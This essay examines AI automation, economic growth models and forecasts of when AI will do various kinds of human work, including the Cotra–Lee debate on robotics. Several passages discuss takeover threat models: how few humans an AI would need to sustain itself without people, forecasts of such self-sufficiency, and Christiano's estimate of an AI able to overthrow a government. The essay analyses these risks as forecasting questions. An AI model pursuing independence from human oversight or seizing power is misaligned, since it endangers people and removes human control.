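Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. Work that people could do remotely at a computer is perhaps a third of the economy. Unlimited amounts of it would raise output by 50% if σ is 0.5 and by 19% if σ is 0.3. This calculation leaves the replaced office workers idle, as in the column of the table where nobody moves. The gain would be larger if they found other work.

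Their full model adds a feedback loop: automation raises output, some of that output funds research, and research leads to more automation. In the slower of two versions, machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as in American business since 1950. Income per person in 2060 is then only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the faster version, the gap is 9.5 points throughout the economy, as it has been in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, so something outside the model would have to prevent that.

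Growth in the first version is slow partly because the model assumes that machines will go on improving, and taking over tasks, at about the speed they did before modern AI. Even with weak links, at the model's elasticity of 0.3, the 95/5 example allows output to rise 72-fold eventually. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation to come sooner. In the unfinished draft *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham, like Binder, treats forecasts of modest growth as forecasts that AGI is decades away.

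The historical data are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes about half of past growth to automation. In their March draft, they estimate that stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated 87% of later productivity growth in American business.

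Part of the disagreement with Binder arises because the two sides measure different things. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten class, comforting a patient with dementia through the night, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. A machine economy could do without most of these. Binder counts physical output, and he argues that his growth rates don't depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters. Gross domestic product could rise slowly because childcare had become a large and expensive part of it, while the number of factories doubled every year or two. Rewiring is a more serious problem for Binder, because factories also need electricians.

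### Which work does growth depend on?

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires people or machines to do ever more of it, or requires it to become ever more valuable. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while both the amount of that work and its value stay limited. He suggests that bottlenecks include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, moving goods and doing science. He thinks hospitality, the arts, design, the work of judges and academic economics may be supplementary.

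The model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every job, given enough compute, and that compute will keep growing without limit. Some jobs might take so much compute that it makes sense to leave them to people at first. But if one of these jobs is a bottleneck, the human work becomes scarcer relative to everything else as compute grows, and its wage rises. Eventually the wage exceeds the cost of even very inefficient automation, and that job is automated too. Only supplementary work, which isn't a bottleneck, can be left entirely to people forever.

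From then on, doubling the compute almost doubles output, since people no longer hold anything back. Output therefore grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does the research, output grows faster still, at

g × (1 + 1/β),

where g is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 30% a year and β is 2, output grows by 45%. Growth does not run away in this model unless the growth of compute does.

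People can still earn money because compute is scarce. If a worker does a job that would otherwise use ten units of compute, those units can be used for something else, and the worker's pay reflects what the compute produces in that use. Nobody would pay more, since the AI could do the job instead. People still do supplementary jobs because they earn less than it would cost to automate the work.

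In the following made-up example, all human work together is equivalent to 100 units of compute, each of which produces one unit of output.

| Compute | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Wages stay the same while everything else grows. In the last row, output would fall by only 0.5% if half the workers stopped working.

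Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot end up lower than before AGI, though some workers may lose a great deal. If total wages did fall below that level, people could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. The proof fails if they would also need another scarce input, such as land, because the AI economy might outbid them for it. Hanson's model, in which wages eventually collapse, is compatible with such a constraint, since doubling every input in the model less than doubles output, as would happen if land were also needed but stayed fixed.

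While a true bottleneck remains, the split of income is almost the reverse. In the 95/5 example, the machines' work is so plentiful that an extra hour of it is worth nothing, and nearly all the income goes to the people doing the last five tasks. Jones and Tonetti get the same result when some tasks always need people, and the owners' share eventually falls to zero. If machines then learn the last five tasks, pay drops to the cost of the compute that could replace people's work. In these models, people could therefore be paid best shortly before they stop being needed. Restrepo finds that the drop in pay is sudden when a new algorithm causes it and gradual when the economy is waiting for enough compute.

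Restrepo's model takes the growing supply of compute as given and leaves out who makes the chips. It also assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a job requires. It therefore describes an economy where Lee's problem has already been solved, and cannot show whether or when that will happen.

### People as the hands of AI

Until robots can do the last physical tasks, AI could tell people how to do them. In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar call this AI-directed human labour and expect it to be the first stage of an industrial explosion, because it requires better AI but not better robots. An AI might monitor workers through the cameras and microphones on their phones and advise them as they work. It could also use the recordings to improve how a whole factory runs, and coordinate large numbers of people on a complicated project.

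This would make retraining easier, because someone who had never repaired a pump could follow instructions one step at a time. But instructions can't give a beginner the steady hand that welding requires.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They combine three gains:

- AI could bring average manual workers up to the level of the best, which they think would make them two to six times as productive. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
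- Better planning could bring average firms up to the level of the top ones, which are about three times as productive.
- Office workers whose jobs had gone to AI could switch to manual work, which might double the number of manual workers.

Multiplying these gives 12 to 36, so their figure of ten is already cautious, but it may still be too high. The top firms probably owe part of their lead to better workers and machines, so some of the gain is counted twice. The extra workers would also need equipment, just as AI researchers need chips. If the elasticity were 0.5, ten times as much labour using the same machines would raise output only 1.8-fold. Night shifts and better management would get more out of the existing machines, but a tenfold rise in output would probably require many new factories.

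The same arrangement could keep AI going with far fewer people than it needs today. In a debate over how few would be enough, Cotra suggested a thousand and Lee guessed tens of millions. Lee argued that if a thousand people were enough, the AI would not need people at all, because it could use robots instead, even if they broke down every week and had to be replaced.

Cotra replied that robots would do most of the work and a few thousand people would do only the remaining tasks, as in today's most automated factories, where someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee still thought a few thousand was too few, but he wasn't sure whether it would take millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people.

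The number of people needed depends mainly on how many posts must be staffed around the clock. Each such post takes 4.2 people, so a thousand people could fill about 240, far too few for today's supply chain, in which ASML alone buys from roughly 5,000 suppliers. Twenty million people could fill almost five million posts. If we guess that the chain has 50,000 essential sites and each needs one person on duty, about 210,000 people would be enough, not counting those who feed and house them. Cotra's thousands would therefore be enough only with a much simpler supply chain or robots that could wait for a visiting technician. Lee's tens of millions seem more than an AI would need to maintain itself, but not more than it would need to run an economy as large and varied as today's.

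### How quickly the human share can shrink

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much freelance computer work AI can do without help. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, such as animations, floor plans and data analysis. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

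The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% by the middle of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The share of these projects that still needed a person fell from 97.5% to 58.7% in 13 months.

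One bad part can make a whole project fail. A client will reject an advertisement with good animation if the sound is badly timed. If each project had ten parts that all had to be right, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in the share of projects completed would mean that the success rate on each part had gone from 69% to 92%. AI may therefore have been doing much of the work in 2025 while finishing few projects. By the same reasoning, a job can seem safe for years and then be automated quickly once AI can do all but a few of its parts. Some of the rise also came from a better test setup. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety gave the agents more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised their work before they submitted it.

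How hard a project is for people is a poor guide to whether AI will fail at it. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. The agents finished some coding and digital art projects in minutes, but could not transcribe music or test a real-time video game, which a skilled person can do quickly. AI also could not reliably judge the work. An automated judge that had matched human verdicts on earlier models gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. The judge had trouble operating the software needed to inspect the files, which was also why the agents failed.

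The index covers only part of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues took projects from 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They left out jobs that involve dealing with other people, jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and some work that was hard to inspect on their platform, including the programming that runs behind a website. Employees have to do many of these things. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

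Mazeika and colleagues also excluded physical work, even local photography, which needs little more than a person with a camera in the right place. The jobs on Lee's list also require someone on site to use tools, so the rapid rise in the index is weak evidence of how soon machines will do them.

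## How long will human labour remain necessary?

AI will probably take over some kinds of work years before others, so a forecast is useful only if it is clear which work it covers. Most dates people quote are for one of four events: AI doing AI research without people, AI doing all the work people do at a computer, machines doing all work, or AI becoming able to survive if every human died.

### Four events and their dates

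*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the first two events for the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*. The first milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which arrives when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks and can do all white-collar work. The group's forecast for AI research assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI progress much.

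The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away, but AI's success in mathematics changed his mind, as he explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). AI is best at well-defined problems whose answers it can check. Patel thinks such problems matter even more in AI research than in mathematics, because an AI company mainly wants to know whether a method works, while mathematicians also want to understand why. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said it was totally wrong to think that today's models could already do all office work, because they lack basic abilities to learn. He expects automated AI research to supply those abilities.

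Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects human labour to remain necessary for longer, a view he set out in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project (Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of a panel of experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. For the panel, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

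As of early 2026, the newest large survey of AI researchers was the one Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the survey's main dates. The forecasts for self-sufficient AI come from Cotra, who published hers in January 2026, and Lee, who gave his in his debate with her.

| Event | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
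| AI research | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably in 2027 |
| AI research | Patel, November 2026 | Within a couple of years |
| All white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Matching the best experts in every field | Patel, November 2026 | By 2030 |
| Beating every human expert | Erdil, November 2026 | About 20% before 2029 |
| Nearly all non-physical work | Expert panel, spring 2026 | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
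| Every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
| Full automation | Erdil, November 2026 | Median 2040 |
| Every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% by 2116 |
| Survival without people | Cotra, January 2026 | Possible by 2031, more likely than not by 2036 |
| Survival without people | Lee, 2026 | Under 10% by 2046, median 2076, 10 to 20% never |

The panel's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and 75% by 2065 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, in about 2057. These dates are for when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives.

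Different definitions explain only part of the spread in the forecasts. Cotra expects AI that can run mines and chip factories by 2036, while the panel doesn't expect AI that can do office work until the 2050s. Cotra's event is not harder in every way, since an AI could keep itself running without being an excellent lawyer. But a machine that could run the whole chip industry could probably do most office jobs too, so Cotra and the panel must also disagree about how fast AI is improving.

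### All tasks by 2047, all jobs by 2116

Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second event should not come later than the first. Yet the date given for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. In the previous survey, a year earlier, the gap was even larger, with dates of 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

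*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to the need for economic deployment as well as ability in full automation. That cannot be the whole explanation, because respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption. They were also told to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Some may have ignored these instructions.

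The order of the questions probably matters too. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to consider particular ones, such as surgeon, and name one they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them of difficult work that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. The exact year of 2116 is also uncertain because it is 93 years away and partly an extrapolation. Grace and colleagues asked some people only for probabilities 10, 20 and 50 years ahead and fitted curves to the answers.

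Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But changing the wording moved the predicted date by more than the gap between Cotra's median and Lee's. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers had not settled on a view in 2023, but it doesn't strongly support either date.

People may keep working after their labour stops being necessary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 accurate forecasters, which ended in February 2026. The economists' median forecast was that 55% of American adults would still have a job or be looking for one in 2050 even with rapid AI progress, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. The figure was 62.6% in 2025. Both Cotra and these economists could be right,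 because customers may still want human waiters when machines can run the factories.

### Robots, and how much AI could speed them up

Cotra and Lee disagree most directly about robots. Cotra expects companies to automate physical work alongside software. She asked Lee whether, if robots had bodies as good as ours and production doubled every year, he would simply extrapolate that growth to the number of robots an AI economy needs. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably as production grows, but replied that a robot will not be worth buying if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week.

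Lee's median is 50 years, and only 10 to 20 of those are for mass production after a good prototype, so he must think the prototype and everything else could easily take another 30 to 40. The tests in unfamiliar homes support Cotra's view that control matters more than robot bodies, at least for housework, but there is almost no public evidence about wear.

A second disagreement is about how much very capable AI could speed up physical engineering. Suppose Lee's 50 years consisted of 40 years of engineering and ten of building factories and robots. If AI made the engineering ten times as fast from the start but didn't speed up the building, the total would be 14 years. If it made the engineering only three times as fast, the total would be about 23. The split is invented, but it shows that the engineering speedup, which hasn't been measured, could account for most of the difference between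 Lee's and Cotra's estimates.

AI of that kind may not arrive soon. Erdil gives a 10 to 20% chance that, in the next three years, better software will speed up AI research enough to produce something like ten years of progress in six months, with no new chips. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and also expects this acceleration to remove other weaknesses, such as the large amount of data AI needs to learn a skill. If so, robots would need much less practice with real objects.

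Forecasters and AI researchers also disagree about how likely AI progress is to speed up sharply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, and superforecasters gave 8%. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

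Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found a similar divide between Anthropic's staff and American workers. Most of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of their current work, while only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own jobs. Part of this gap exists because the two groups do different jobs, with few people at AI companies working in manual trades such as plumbing. Company staff also see unreleased models, but they have motives to believe that their work will be important.

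The AI Futures Project's 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher depends heavily on METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues infer from that study that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance even in the most aggressive version of their model. When they kept only the runs that matched the new figure, half produced a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027.

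The result was so unlikely under the model that the model may be wrong in ways this filtering does not correct, and the group is still looking for the reason. Simple extrapolations without the full model mostly give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. If Tadepalli is right that extra chips caused much of Anthropic's acceleration, those dates are probably too early as well.

### Will people allow it?

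In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. Narayanan had said in a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), that no milestone a company reaches in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

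Cotra allows only a couple of years for such delays within the AI industry, because AI companies like new technology and sell little that needs a regulator's approval. This is convincing for software research, where a company can change its methods in a day, but less so for power stations, mines and data centres, which need land and permits.

American voters have begun to refuse some of those permits. On 3 November 2026 they voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

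The votes show that local resistance is widespread, but they are weak evidence of a long national delay. A company that one town rejects can try another, and none of the complaints Capital B listed was about machines taking jobs. Many people do worry about jobs, though. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll in which 64% of Americans held that view and about eight in ten thought it very important for the government to protect workers. President Trump, however, opposes slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage.

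In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI research. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

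Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets. If nobody slows down, he sees a one-in-three chance of an AI able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). Such an AI might still need people to run its power stations.

A deliberate slowdown could make most of the early dates in the table wrong even if the forecasts were right about the technology. Rules in only one country would have less effect. Chinese companies make nearly all humanoid robots, so an American ban on using them in factories could preserve American jobs for years while the robots kept improving elsewhere.

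### How earlier forecasts turned out

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would reach only 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

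The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made similar mistakes. Its median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes forecasts of whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems by 2040. The most confident quarter of experts put the probability at 81% and the least confident quarter put it at 30%, and AI met that condition in 2026.

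The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and they later revised that estimate to 75%. By November, the group thought that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

Its dates also depend on personal judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because a new model had impressed him so much that he lowered the required task length from three years of a person's work to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what length of task would be enough.

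Forecasts of physical technology have often been too optimistic. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, but Tesla had none in service that year. Brooks argues that serving customers at large scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen, and that people wrongly assume growth will happen on its own.

But pessimists have made mistakes too. State of AI's *why we were wrong about humanoids* reviews a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off. Investment instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $3 billion in 2025. The prediction rested on doubts about whether customers would pay for the robots' work, and those doubts may still prove right.

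### A 0.4% chance, three years on

The most detailed pessimistic forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), covers both software and physical work. It estimates the chance that AI will do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour by 2043. It lists ten necessary steps, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiplies the probabilities together. The table groups these steps.

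| Steps | Probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, fast learning, running cost below $25 an hour | 60%, 40%, 16% | 3.8% |
| Good cheap robots, enough chips and power | 60%, 46% | 28% |
| No derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or depression | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90%, 95% | 38% |
| All ten | | 0.4% |

The estimated probability that running costs will fall far enough now looks much too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based it on a guess that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times the top speed of an H100, though they allowed for a wide range around that figure. Current models complete about two-fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index with far less hardware than the central guess would require.

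If all three steps in the first row were certain, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that manufacturing would be easy if 100,000 silicon wafers were enough, so AI that needs less hardware would also make a sufficient supply of chips more likely. Also raising the chance of enough chips and power from 46% to 90% would bring the total to 20%.

So their reasoning no longer supports a figure below 1%, even though their deadline is 17 years away. Their remaining pessimism comes from robots, war and regulation, and the last three years of software progress provide little direct evidence about those.

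Lee told Cotra before their debate that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, so his median of 50 years already allows for fast progress in software. If those abilities came five years earlier than he expected, that alone should shorten his forecast by at most five years. The forecast should shorten by much more only if AI turns out to be very good at designing and repairing machines. Unexpectedly fast progress in software should shorten Cotra's forecast more, because she thinks that robots mainly lack good control.

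### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee agreed on most of what to watch over the next two or three years:

- **Number of humanoid robots.** Both would follow production, and a rapid rise would shorten Lee's forecast.
- **Hands.** Cotra wants a graph of how fast robotic hands are improving. She would also like to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the problem is cost, which usually falls with experience. If not, engineers still have something to discover.
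- **Cost and repairs.** Lee would shorten his forecast if robots became cheap and easy to repair sooner than he expects.
- **Unfamiliar tasks.** Cotra would lengthen her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robots stopped getting better at coping with changes around them.
- **People in the supply chain.** Cotra wants to know which jobs at TSMC and in power stations still need people, and how many people AI needs in total. She expects both to shrink over the next few years.

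If specialised machines spread quickly while humanoids stayed rare, Cotra would still see progress, but Lee would take it as a sign that people were keeping the last few per cent of each job.

Humanoid shipments are the only item on this list with regular public figures, and few of the robots counted do industrial work. Erdil has offered an earlier test of control: he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to direct robots through simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. A robot could pass that test and still wear out in a week, so Lee would also need repair records.
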